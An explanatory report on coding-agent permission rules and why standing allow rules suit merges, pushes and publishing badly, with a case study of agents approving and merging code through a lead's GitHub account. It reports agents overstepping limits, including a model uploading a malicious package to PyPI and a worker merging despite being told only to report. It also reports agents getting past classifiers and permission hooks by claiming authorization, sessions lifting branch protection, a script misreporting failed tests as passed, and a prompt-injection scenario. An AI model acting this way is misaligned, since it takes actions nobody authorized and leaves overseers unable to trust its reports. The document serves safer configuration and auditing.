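In all five tools, a rule for shell commands matches the text of a command rather than its effect. Different commands can produce the same result, so no practical list of patterns covers every command that changes `main`. Anthropic writes that a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Cursor says much the same about its allow lists. The UT Austin lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* list among common misunderstandings the belief that a deny rule for one deletion command means an agent can never delete files.

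If an allow rule fails to match in Manual mode, the developer sees an extra prompt. If a deny rule fails to match, the other rules and the permission mode decide whether the command runs. Deny rules are still useful when an agent tries to merge in the ordinary way because merging seems helpful. Anthropic recommends the sandbox for limits that don't depend on how a command is written.

A rule can allow or refuse merges, but its pattern can't express "merge only if a colleague has approved", because the text `gh pr merge 412` doesn't show whether anyone has approved the pull request.

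In the example file, `Bash(gh pr *)` allows merges through the command line, and `mcp__github__*` allows them through the MCP server. If a developer removes only the first entry, the agent can still merge without a prompt. `Bash(git push *)` also lets the agent push commits directly to `main` if the server accepts them.

### How common broad rules are

When Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default, it reported that 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands as of June 2026. It also reported that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had interpreter rules, such as `Bash(python:*)`. An interpreter runs whatever program it is given, and a Python program can do nearly anything the developer's account can, so Anthropic considers these rules essentially the same as allowing everything. The share was growing by about five percentage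 points every five weeks.

The wording leaves it unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had created a rule. In the first case, 48% of active users had a rule that allows practically anything, and almost nobody who wrote a rule by hand kept to narrow ones. In the second, about 24% of active users had such a broad rule. Either way, broad rules were common. The growth figure covers a period before auto mode became the default in August. The trend may not have continued since then, because people who see fewer prompts have less reason to write rules.

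Anthropic also found that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Anthropic had a reason to highlight these numbers, because it was arguing for replacing prompts with its classifier, but it counted them directly from its own users' settings and sessions.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that "a sizable minority" of internal users let Codex run every command beginning with `python`, but they don't give a percentage. One configuration file gave standing permission to start another copy of Codex with its safeguards switched off. Trębacz and colleagues blame frustration with frequent prompts, often for mundane network calls or simple scripts. Unfamiliarity with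 the tool is probably not the main explanation, since these users work at the company that makes it.

Neither company reports how many people have saved a rule for merging, pushing or commenting. Rules that allow any command or any Python program also allow those actions, except in Claude Code's auto mode, which doesn't apply such rules. The published figures don't count narrower entries such as `Bash(gh pr *)` separately.

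## Why advance consent fits these actions badly

When the developer in the invoice case saved `Bash(gh pr merge *)`, pull request 412 did not exist yet. Suppose the agent was then working on pull request 371, which fixed a typo on a help page, and the company released new versions by hand. A week later, a colleague set up automatic deployment from `main`. The saved rule didn't change, but it now lets the agent send code to customers without asking.

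How much harm a merge can do depends on what the pull request changes, which branch it targets and what happens automatically afterwards. The developer approved `gh pr merge` to publish a corrected typo, and couldn't have known any of this about pull request 412 when saving the rule. The command itself contains almost none of this information. GitHub stores the target branch with the pull request, and the author can change it after opening. Anyone who can push to the working branch can add commits until the merge.

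A permission prompt shows little more than those words. Its advantage is that it appears when the pull request exists and the developer can still look at it.

The rule also stays in place after the reason for it is gone. The developer wanted 371 merged, and the agent merged it the same afternoon. *Stop asking me*, a developer's account of configuring Claude Code, illustrates how such leftover rules can build up. One project's settings held 226 one-off entries, some containing secret access tokens, and each recorded a decision made while the developer was trying to finish something else. Two weeks after switching to a clean list of six lines, the developer found more than 130 new entries, having gone back to approving commands without noticing how the file was changing.

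Permissions that make sense one at a time can also add up to something nobody meant to allow. Suppose the developer saved `Bash(gh pr review *)` so that the agent could post notes on colleagues' code. That rule also covers approving. The repository requires one approval before a merge, and GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. But on a colleague's pull request, an agent with both the review and merge rules can give the required approval through the developer's login and then merge. The developer may have saved each rule expecting a person to handle the other step. The harness allows both commands because it checks them separately and each matches a saved rule.

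A rule that allows pushing can have a similar effect. The agent can add a commit after a colleague has approved the pull request and then merge it, unless the repository cancels approvals when new commits arrive. A list of 226 entries contains 25,425 possible pairs. Most of them are harmless, but nobody checks every pair when reading a settings file.

Claude Code's classifier sometimes interprets consent too broadly in the same way, even though it has access to what the user typed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. "Clean up the PR" doesn't mention force pushing, for example, and approving one action doesn't mean approving the next similar one. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, whereas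 a saved rule treats every command it matches as already authorized.

### Why a rule for tests does little harm

`Bash(npm test *)` has all the same features. A developer who saves it doesn't know what the tests will contain next month, and the rule stays in force after the task ends and combines with other rules. The same command can also run a different program in another repository. *Stop asking me* makes this point about a similar command, `npm run build`.

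Even so, few developers will regret the rule. A test run normally happens on the developer's own machine, nobody else sees it, and an unnecessary one takes a minute. The developer doesn't need to foresee each run because almost any run is acceptable. Not knowing the details in advance becomes a problem when some possible outcomes are bad and hard to undo.

Some test scripts affect systems beyond the machine they run on, for example by emptying a shared database before each run. An agent that can edit files without asking could write such a script itself. For that reason, Anthropic designed auto mode to set aside saved rules for package managers' run commands, as it does for interpreters.

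### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it may be overeager, make an honest mistake, be redirected by someone else's text, or pursue a goal of its own. The company keeps an internal log of incidents and has published adapted versions of several, but it doesn't say whether a saved rule was in force in any of them. They are therefore evidence of what agents try and of what a rule could let through.

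An overeager agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. For example, the agent asked to "clean up old branches" issued a command to delete branches on the server. In Manual mode, the prompt would have shown something like `git push origin --delete` and the branch names. A user who meant only local branches could have spotted the error from the word `origin`, Git's usual name for the copy on the server. If the user had already allowed `Bash(git push *)`, which matches that command, the prompt would not have appeared.

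In another case from the log, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check. The person may well have wanted the deployment, but a permission rule that ends in an asterisk covers any option, including that one. A prompt would have shown the new option right after the failure, which is a good time for a person to ask why the check failed.

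Prompts don't catch everything an overeager agent does. One agent hit a login error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other credentials. The search only read data, so it might not have triggered a prompt in Manual mode. A prompt might have appeared only once the agent used a credential it found, perhaps in a command that looked ordinary.

An honest mistake is a mistake about the facts. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to somebody else. A standing permission to cancel jobs would have seemed reasonable, since the user had asked for a cancellation, but the agent still wouldn't have known which job the user meant. A prompt that showed the job's name would probably have let the user catch the mistake. A prompt that showed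 only an identification number would have helped much less. A prompt for `gh pr merge 412` has the same weakness, because a developer who can't remember whether the invoice fix is 412 or 421 has to look it up.

Prompt injection is text placed in a file, page or tool result to redirect the agent. Suppose a developer asks an agent only to summarize new pull requests in a public repository. A stranger has opened pull request 430 and written in its description that the maintainers have approved it and that agents should merge it. If the agent tries to merge it, a permission prompt will look odd to the developer, who asked only for a summary. A saved rule that allows merging removes that prompt. In auto mode the rule also skips the classifier, so the stranger may have to fool only the agent's model.

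Newer models resist prompt injection better. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, then its newest model, had the best result yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attack that does succeed can still use every rule the developer has saved.

A misaligned model, in Anthropic's sense, pursues a goal of its own. In March 2026, the company wrote that it evaluates every model it releases for this but didn't currently see it in practice. Prompts would offer relatively weak protection against such a model, since it could choose commands that look routine. With a standing permission, it wouldn't even need to disguise the actions covered. Claude Code also keeps many saved rules in a text file inside the repository, where an agent could read which actions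 run without a prompt.

### Three incidents from 2026

In three public cases from 2026, agents published a package, reached external systems or merged a change without authorization. None of the published accounts lists a saved rule as a cause.

The publishing case comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security tests. In one, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5 "went to extensive lengths" to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. The model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the open internet.

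Anthropic partly blames the configuration, but it also found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it showed recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The tendency to miss such evidence matters for any saved rule that covers publishing. A developer might save the rule while the agent is practising on a private test registry, and from then on rely on the agent to notice when the registry is the real one.

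Incidents this serious appear to be rare. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including evaluations and training environments, and found no others as severe or worse. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saw related behaviour when it asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations. In this case the internet access was deliberate, as was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time, though the institute has since changed that practice. As with an over-broad credential, the model had more access than the task needed.

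In both sets of tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases, and the tasks involved breaking into systems. The one-in-five rate is therefore a poor guide to how an agent behaves when fixing invoices.

The 24 September merge in Grazier's repository, which broke a written rule, is closer to everyday work. The agent's credential allowed more than the project's owner wanted, and the only restriction was text for the model to read.

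All three cases support limits on credentials and network access at least as strongly as they support permission prompts. They show that capable agents sometimes publish, merge or access outside systems when nobody asked them to, but not how often a saved rule lets them do this.

### What AI companies report about unauthorized actions

A standing permission matters more if the model often tries things the user did not authorize. AI companies publish some evidence on this in system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

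In the June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Analysis of its internal activity indicated that it is aware of transgressing when it does. This doesn't fit neatly into any of the four causes. Like an overeager agent, the model is serving the user's goal, but it apparently isn't confused about the limits. More careful wording in the instructions file may not help much with an agent that already recognizes the limit.

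Anthropic reported in September that, while monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model getting past safety classifiers or faulty permission hooks, in some cases by claiming more authorization than the user had given. In very rare cases, the model started further agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model).

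An agent that produces 500 responses a day takes 20 working days to reach 10,000, so one developer might go a month or much longer without such a case. A company running a thousand agents at that pace could have up to 50 a day. The figure includes only workarounds that the monitoring caught. It would exclude an unwanted merge that matches an allow rule, because the agent has nothing to work around.

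According to the same card, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, but it accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. An agent that accepts such claims more readily could be more easily persuaded by a pull request description that says the maintainers have already agreed.

Anthropic released the next version, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. The two names refer to one underlying model, with stronger safeguards in Fable (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The system card has a section on the model's propensity to publish harmful content to public package registries (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic therefore now tests for the behaviour in the PyPI incident.

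Test results need some caution because the model often recognizes when it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity during its automated behavioural audit. They found that in 43% of the transcripts, awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on behaviour. An agent that asks before merging in a test might therefore behave differently in a real repository.

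OpenAI reports that, in realistic browsing and workplace settings, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorized transactions or losing data.

A newer model doesn't always behave better. In its automated audit, Anthropic found slightly more misaligned behaviour overall in Mythos 5.1 than in Opus 5, though less than in Mythos 5. A saved rule has no field for the model or an expiry date, so a rule that a developer saves after months of good experience with one model still applies after a switch to the next.

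### The case for standing permissions

The developer in *Stop asking me* was merging 33 commits for a production release, pushing to three remote repositories and watching Slack for users' problem reports when Claude Code asked for the fourteenth time whether it could read the cloud service's logs. For every prompt, the developer had to read the command, decide whether it was safe, approve it and find the right place in the release again. By distracting the developer during a release, the prompts may have added some risk of their own.

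The developer had tried to solve this with narrow rules. They collected more than 80 patterns and spent a week adjusting colons, spaces and asterisks, but prompts kept appearing. In the end they allowed every shell command, which stopped the interruptions from chained commands, and added three deny rules against the most destructive deletions. The developer calls the broad rule a deliberate choice for experienced people who have already agreed with the agent on the work.

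There is a good case for advance consent. If a person has authorized a release, asking again about each of its steps usually adds nothing. Anthropic found that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Some people approve without reading, so that figure overstates how often they wanted the action, but a large majority of proposed actions are probably fine. Companies also routinely rely on advance consent. A new colleague gets permission to merge in their first weeks and may keep it for years without anybody approving each merge.

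The comparison with a colleague is only partly convincing. A colleague has usually heard that the release is on hold until Thursday, and will have to explain a bad merge on Friday. An agent has only the context that its session contains. The other arguments are sound, but they apply much better to reading logs than to merging. A rough calculation makes the difference clearer. A prompt saves more than it costs if

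share of actions that are unwanted × chance that the person notices × cost of an unwanted action > cost of answering the prompt

Suppose answering a prompt takes half a minute and an unnecessary test run wastes one minute. Even if the person catches every unnecessary run, prompts save time only if more than half of all runs are unnecessary. For merges, suppose the person spends two minutes looking at the pull request and catches half of the unwanted ones, and that each unwanted merge wastes eight hours of the team's work. The prompt then saves time if more than one merge in 120 is unwanted. These numbers are invented, and some losses, such as a day of customers' orders, are hard to express in minutes. But the two thresholds are far enough apart that quite different guesses would lead to the same conclusion.

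Broad permission for routine, recoverable commands probably makes it more useful to ask about external actions. People who see fewer prompts about logs and tests have more attention left for a prompt about a merge.

In the release that *Stop asking me* describes, the fourteen prompts were for reading logs. The external actions were the merge and the pushes to three remotes. Prompts for those alone might have interrupted the developer about four times, when the person in charge of a release may want to look anyway. For a release with dozens of merges, the developer could list the pull requests in the session's instructions, which auto mode's classifier reads. This is still advance consent, but it is limited to the listed pull requests and ends with the session.

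The developer likewise treats production deployments and sending messages as separate decisions, even with every shell command allowed. Claude's Slack messages went out in the developer's name, and the developer couldn't edit or delete them through the tools in use. The rule `Bash(*)` doesn't separate these actions from others, since it matches a deployment command as well as a log search. The developer therefore recommends preparing releases in an environment without write access to production, unless the task needs that access.

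## Twelve weeks of merges through one person's account

Bashi AI is a London startup whose software analyses borrowers' financial documents for credit funds. Between July and October 2026, coding agents prepared most of its pull requests and approved and merged many of them through people's GitHub accounts. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) compares GitHub's records of 786 merged pull requests with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions. Manji is the company's technical lead, and the agents in those sessions used Manji's GitHub login.

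The study shows what evidence is left after agents have spent weeks approving and merging with a developer's login. It doesn't list the sessions' saved rules or permission modes, so it can't show how many prompts a stricter setup would have produced.

### How the team worked

The engineering team was Manji and two software engineers. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. An orchestrator session kept track of the work, wrote instructions for the others and ran the merges. A project-management session read the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. Other sessions each built one feature or handled one data task, and any session could start a second agent, called a worker, to do a single step. Manji's account had permission to open, approve and merge pull requests and to change the branch protection settings. The engineers used agents too, through their own accounts. No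 agent had an account of its own.

The company wanted someone other than the author to approve the pull request, and a required check named `test` to pass, before any change reached `main` or any release reached the `production` branch. A push to `production` deployed the product automatically. Branch protection covered only these two branches, and for the first two months administrators could merge without an approval.

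Of the 786 pull requests, 229 carried an explicit sign of an agent, such as a line naming it as co-author. Another 428 came from the lead's account without such a sign. Manji also counted these as agent-associated because sessions opened nearly all of that account's pull requests. That brings the total to 657, or 84%. The transcripts support this inference where Manji could check it, with the opening command present for 330 of 342 such pull requests. Of the remaining 129 pull requests, 63 came from a bot that updates software libraries and 66 from the engineers' accounts without any marker. Agents may have written some of those 66.

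### Matching transcripts to GitHub's records

GitHub stores which account approved or merged a pull request, and when. A Claude Code transcript stores the commands an agent issued. To match the two records, Manji searched about 2,240 session files for every form of approval and merge command, including direct calls to GitHub's API, the team's own scripts, and loops over lists of pull requests.

Manji then matched each command to the GitHub event that followed it. A direct command could come up to ten minutes before the event, and a script that waited for tests before merging could come up to four hours before. In a hand check of 15 approvals and 15 merges, every match was right except one merge. Manji had credited that merge to a command that had been stopped, but a later agent command had performed it, so an agent had still done the merging.

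Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so the surviving ones begin on 14 September, and all of them come from Manji's machine. For the engineers' accounts, the study has GitHub's records and the engineers' answers to a short survey.

### The test applied to every merge

An approval is weak evidence if it refers to an earlier version of the change, and so is a test that passed only after the merge. Manji's Algorithm 1 therefore checks the commit and the time of both. GitHub stores a commit identifier and a submission time with each review, which makes this possible. For a pull request with head commit *h*, merged at time *t*, the procedure is:

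1. Look for an approval of *h*, submitted before *t* by an account other than the author's. It must be that reviewer's latest review before the merge, and nobody may have dismissed it.
2. Find every run of the required check on *h* that started before *t*, and take the one that started last. It must have succeeded and finished before *t*.
3. Pass the merge only if both conditions hold.

Suppose a colleague approves pull request 412 at 13:40 and its tests pass at 13:45. At 13:50 the agent pushes a small correction, and the tests start again. The agent merges at 14:00, and the new run passes at 14:05. The pull request's page will show an approval and a successful test run, but the merge met neither condition, because the approval was for the earlier commit and the tests on the new commit were still running at 14:00.

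GitHub should already guarantee the result on a protected branch with enforcement on. The recalculation is useful because it works even if enforcement was off. It finds merges made while somebody had switched protection off, merges into branches that protection didn't cover, and merges where a script misreported the test results.

The results below leave out the library-update bot.

| Period in 2026 | Merges | Approval of the head commit | Check passed on the head commit | Passed Algorithm 1 |
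| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Setup, 21 July to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced, 3 to 16 October | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 |
| Enforced, merges into `main` only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |

In the setup period, the most common problem was missing approval. The tests had passed before 379 of the 391 merges, but 264 merges had no approval from a second account, and in 22 more the approval was for an earlier commit. Most of these merges were made before the rule existed. In the transition period, the rule was in force, but the team suspended it for individual merges. From 3 October enforcement stayed on, and the only failures were six merges into unprotected working branches.

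From 28 September onward, GitHub's branch protection dismissed 106 approvals because the head commit had changed. This affected a quarter of all pull requests outside the library updates. In all but one of those pull requests, somebody approved the new head before the merge. The exception was a production release that went out during an emergency and got its approval five hours later.

### 71 approvals with no known decision-maker

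All 263 merges to `main` in the enforced period passed the test, as each had an approval from a second account and a passing check before it merged. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent session using the lead's account. GitHub recorded each of these as an ordinary approval by Manji.

The engineers approved the 185 merged pull requests that the lead's account had opened, because that account couldn't approve its own. The engineers' accounts opened the other 78. Another engineer approved seven of those, and an agent approved the remaining 71 through the lead's account. In 57 of the 71, the change itself also carried an agent's marker. An agent had helped build the change and another had approved it, but GitHub's record showed one person checking another's work.

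The pattern was already complete when the transition period began. From 28 September to 16 October, the lead's account approved 86 pull requests from colleagues, and a session submitted every approval. The account also made 317 of the 332 merges in those weeks. Sessions issued the merge command or ran a merge script for 262 of the 317 and set up GitHub's automatic merging for 24 more. One-off agent scripts made another 24, and the source of the remaining seven is unknown.

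These approvals were part of the intended workflow. The project-management session reviewed the engineer's pull request with a model, confirmed that the tests had passed and submitted the approval. For some approvals, a session passed on Manji's decision. Manji left others to sessions instructed to look for faults, and kept no record of which were which.

| Step | What the evidence establishes | What remains unknown |
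| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Reviewing the code | A session reviewed it with a model | What any person read |
| Deciding to accept it | Nothing | Whether Manji or a session decided |
| Submitting the approval | Manji's account, through a session | Nothing further |
| Merging | Manji's account, usually through a session or script | On whose instruction |

Therefore, nobody can now identify who made the decision behind each of the 71 approvals. Manji may have read and accepted most of those changes, or very few.

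The approval script is some cause for concern, though. It accounted for 57 of the 88 approval commands, and it submitted an approval if every check on the head commit had passed. GitHub already required `test` to pass before a merge, so these approvals added little unless Manji or the session had reviewed the code carefully.

Engineers approved the other 192 merges into `main`, with help from agents. One engineer told Manji that review agents "read the diff, run the tests and checks, and draft the review". The engineer then checked the findings, edited what would appear under their name and decided whether to approve. This engineer rated the statement that they read and understood every changed line 3 out of 5, and the other engineer rated it 4.

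Both engineers thought review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values. One found a test that failed in three of five local runs even though GitHub's run had passed. On another occasion, the same engineer approved two pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no field for a precondition, so it recorded both conditional approvals as full ones, and the lead's account merged the pull requests without the fix.

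Only two people responded, so their answers are illustrations. Manji is also the engineers' manager, and nobody is really anonymous on a team of three, so the respondents may have held back criticism.

### Why public records can't show how common this is

In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) studied 29,585 pull requests, mostly from mid-2025, in public repositories where coding agents were active. They classified the account that merged each pull request as human or agent. Only 54 merges (0.24%) came from accounts classified as agents, and they concluded that humans still held almost all authority to merge.

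Their method treats an account as an agent if GitHub labels it a bot or if its login contains a word such as "bot", "copilot" or "claude". It counts an agent that uses an ordinary developer's login as a human. It would presumably have counted the merges at Bashi AI as human, although agents ran the command for nearly all of them.

The classification can also mislead in the other direction. In 33 of the 54 cases, a human had completed a review before a bot carried out the merge, so a human probably made the decision. Chung and Hassan acknowledge that these logs record who executed a merge, not who decided on it. Their 0.24% is a reasonable estimate of how often an openly labelled bot merged, but it is little guide to agents that work through people's accounts. Nobody has measured how many agents work this way.

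A second study suggests that the gate at Bashi AI was stricter than usual. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of agent-written pull requests in a public dataset had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only from agents. Public repositories include many hobby projects, so the comparison with a company that handles confidential documents is loose.

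### Four episodes

Manji also describes four episodes in which agents merged against instructions, outside the gate or on faulty evidence. The study mentions no harm to customers from any of them.

On 19 August a session started a worker to do research and explicitly told it to report back and take no action. The worker merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The team found out from a routine query, not from the worker's report. No transcript survives from August, so this account rests on an incident record from the same day.

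A written rule failed to stop an overeager agent, as in Grazier's repository. Since 3 October, branch protection has blocked merges of unapproved pull requests into `main`, but such an agent could still merge an approved one, whatever its instructions.

Sessions and scripts repeatedly lifted protection to merge pull requests, then restored it. On 25 September one session extended the approval rule to administrators, and an hour later another session lifted that extension. The second session and its workers merged nine pull requests with administrator rights before restoring the rule about two hours later. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. From 30 September, scripts removed the rule for administrators before individual merges and restored it immediately afterwards.

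The later merges took place under a recorded emergency change while the team was fixing a security problem. Manji treats them as violations made under deliberate exceptions, so they don't show agents secretly disabling a safeguard. It is still troubling how easily the protection could be turned off. Agent sessions issued every protection change found in the transcripts, using the same login they used to approve and merge. Someone who later checks only the current settings will see the rule in force and no sign of the ten seconds when it was off. The transcripts would not include changes made on GitHub's website.

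On 1 October, enforcement was still off, so only the merge script was checking test results. After a failed job was rerun, the script read the pull request's combined status when it should have read the required check on the head commit. It treated the tests as passed and merged four pull requests, which the team's change log listed as green. Three of them had a completed run that failed, and the fourth had no run that started before the merge.

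The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on `main` that day, so the four changes may well have been sound. But the log was wrong, and anyone relying on it would have had no reason to look further. The script now looks up the required check itself.

By 14 October the agents had split a redesign of the product's interface into a stack of eight pull requests. The first targeted `main`, and each of the others targeted the branch of the one below it. An engineer approved all eight within ten minutes, each with a written review. At 17:16 UTC the orchestrator ran a single command that merged the top seven one after another, each into the branch below it, in 58 seconds.

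Each merge added a commit to the pull request below. By the time the loop reached that pull request, the engineer's approval referred to an older commit, and the tests on the new commit hadn't started. This happened to six of the seven pull requests. Their tests began roughly 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, and all of them passed.

The merges broke no rule, because they went into working branches that the gate didn't cover. The combined change, 1,325 lines across 56 files, then went through the gate properly. GitHub dismissed the old approval of the bottom pull request, the engineer approved the new head, the tests passed, and the orchestrator's plan ended with a valid merge into `main`. Combining a stack first and checking the result once is a sensible design, but the history can't show whether the engineer looked at the combined change as closely as at its eight parts. It also attributes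 seven merges to the technical lead, who ran none of them by hand.

The whole loop was one tool call, so in a harness that requires approval before each call, a person would have seen one request covering seven merges.

### Corrections that existed only as text

The team responded to agents' mistakes by writing standing corrections into memory files for later sessions to read. It wrote 45 between 21 September and 8 October. A technical mechanism backed three of them and partly backed another seven. The other 35 were text only.

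A model helped sort the 45, and no second person checked the classification, so the exact split is uncertain, though many cases would have to be misclassified to change the overall picture. Much of the imbalance is probably because the team merges more than a hundred pull requests a week, and building a check takes longer than the minute needed to write a sentence.

### What the records mean for an audit

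Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit because prospective clients wanted to know how it protects their documents. In a SOC 2 audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. KPMG's *SOC2* (2025) distinguishes type 1 reports, which cover whether the controls are suitably designed, from type 2 reports, which also cover whether they worked over a period of time. A type 2 report requires months of trustworthy records.

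Under CC8.1, the criterion for software changes, a company should authorize, test, approve and implement each change. The guidance in *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) adds that testing and approval should come before implementation, and that the company should have a process for emergencies. It doesn't require a second person to approve each change. The company describes its own control, and the auditor examines that control.

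METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025), which covers a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how general such a description can be. Its control requires people to authorize, document, test, review and approve changes before they reach production, but doesn't specify who may approve them. A separate criterion on access calls for considering "least privilege and segregation of duties", meaning that nobody should have more access than they need or control every step of a sensitive process.

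Bashi AI chose approval by a non-author as its evidence, which makes the 71 approvals a problem because a reader will take each one to mean that the technical lead examined a colleague's change. By the study's cutoff, 43 of them had reached production, where Manji expects an auditor to look. The six stack merges with outdated approvals went into working branches, so they would probably fall outside the auditor's sample.

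An auditor would probably treat the merges from the transition period differently. Seventeen of them entered a protected branch without meeting the test, of which thirteen received approval afterwards and four never did. Late approval under a recorded emergency procedure is a less serious finding than no approval.

The lead's account could approve a change, merge it and suspend the rule requiring approval, which would be a weakness even if no agent used it. Auditors have long worried about managers who can override controls. At Bashi AI, agents used that power many times a day. If the approvals had come from an account labelled as an agent's, as they do when GitHub's Copilot reviewer approves a pull request, an auditor could at least have seen which ones to ask about.

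All of this is Manji's expectation, and no auditor has assessed the evidence. The study covers one repository at one company, and its enforced period lasted two weeks. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with Claude's help. The history of protection settings relies partly on a change log that agents helped write, and that log wrongly listed four merges as green. The counts from Algorithm 1 are more reliable because they come from GitHub's records and another engineer could rerun them.

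Manji plans to disclose the agent-submitted approvals to the auditor and to give the agents their own identity before the audit. Three days after the study's cutoff, the agents were still using the lead's account.

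## Requiring a person's confirmation for each external action

Nobody can say who decided on 71 of the approvals at Bashi AI, partly because the agents could submit them without stopping to ask. If the harness had paused before each one, a person would at least have answered a question about it. In Claude Code, an ask rule creates that pause. The rules take a few minutes to add, but the person answering may well not notice an unwanted merge.

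### Moving risky entries to ask rules

A developer can start with the list that `/permissions` shows and identify the most harmful command each allow rule would match. The command they had in mind when they saved a rule was probably harmless, so it is a poor guide to what else the rule allows.

In the example file from earlier, the redundant `Bash(git status *)` can go, and `Bash(npm test *)` can stay if the tests don't touch shared systems. The other three entries, `Bash(git push *)`, `Bash(gh pr *)` and `mcp__github__*`, cover external actions. The rewritten file separates reading from acting:

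```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(npm test *)",
      "Bash(gh pr list *)",
      "Bash(gh pr status *)",
      "Bash(gh pr checks *)",
      "Bash(gh pr diff *)",
      "Bash(gh pr view *)",
      "mcp__github__get_*",
      "mcp__github__list_*"
    ],
    "ask": [
      "Bash(gh pr merge *)",
      "Bash(gh pr review *)",
      "Bash(git push *)",
      "Bash(gh release create *)",
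      "Bash(npm publish *)",
      "mcp__github__merge_pull_request",
      "mcp__github__pull_request_review_write",
      "mcp__github__push_files",
      "mcp__github__delete_file",
      "mcp__github__create_gist"
    ]
  }
}
```

The `get_` and `list_` entries rely on the server naming its tools honestly, which is a reasonable assumption for GitHub but a riskier one for an unknown server. The ask list names the risky MCP tools one by one. A single ask rule for `mcp__github__*` would be shorter, but it would also prompt for every read, because an ask rule overrides a narrower allow rule.

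Comments are in neither list, so their handling depends on the permission mode. In auto mode, the classifier blocks comments that are commands to automation. A team that deploys by comment might still want an ask rule for `gh pr comment`.

Deleting the broad allow rules would be enough to require confirmation in Manual mode, where a merge command that matches no rule triggers a prompt. In auto mode, the classifier would then decide, and it can allow a merge that a colleague has approved. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* recommends ask rules for anyone who wants a human checkpoint in auto mode, because the classifier can't approve a matching command on the person's behalf. An ask rule also still applies if someone later saves an allow rule for merging.

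The page's example puts `git push` and `gh pr create` under `ask`. Asking about every push could interrupt people often, because an agent may push after each small correction. The text of a push command often doesn't show which branch it will change, so it is hard to write a pattern that matches only pushes to certain branches. A team whose server protects `main` could reasonably drop the push rule and keep the one for merging.

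In auto mode, a user can also tell the agent "don't push until I review", and the classifier will block pushes. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and the block can be lost if this removes the instruction.

Claude Code's `/auto-mode-setup` command offers to remove allow rules that approve destructive commands, but only from the personal file `~/.claude/settings.json`. The rule in the invoice case came from a prompt, so Claude Code would normally have saved it in the repository's local settings file, which the command doesn't clean up.

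### Commands the rule misses and runs without a person

An ask rule matches the command as the agent writes it. Anthropic gives the example of `git -C <dir> push`, which pushes from another folder and doesn't match `Bash(git push *)`. An agent could also merge by calling GitHub's API with `gh api`. Neither command appears in the new allow list, so Manual mode would still prompt, but in auto mode the classifier would decide. Anthropic suggests a hook that inspects the command's full text, so that the checkpoint doesn't depend on how the command begins.

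Many agents run at night or inside a script, where nobody sees a prompt. According to Anthropic, scripted runs deny calls that need approval unless the surrounding program passes the question to someone, and `dontAsk` mode denies every call that matches an ask rule. Denying the call is the safe outcome for a merge, but with the file above it would also block the push and leave the finished fix on the machine. A team that wants a pull request ready by morning has to allow pushes in those runs and rely on the server to protect `main`.

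An interactive session pauses until a person answers, so an agent that asks to merge at seven in the evening may still be waiting the next day.

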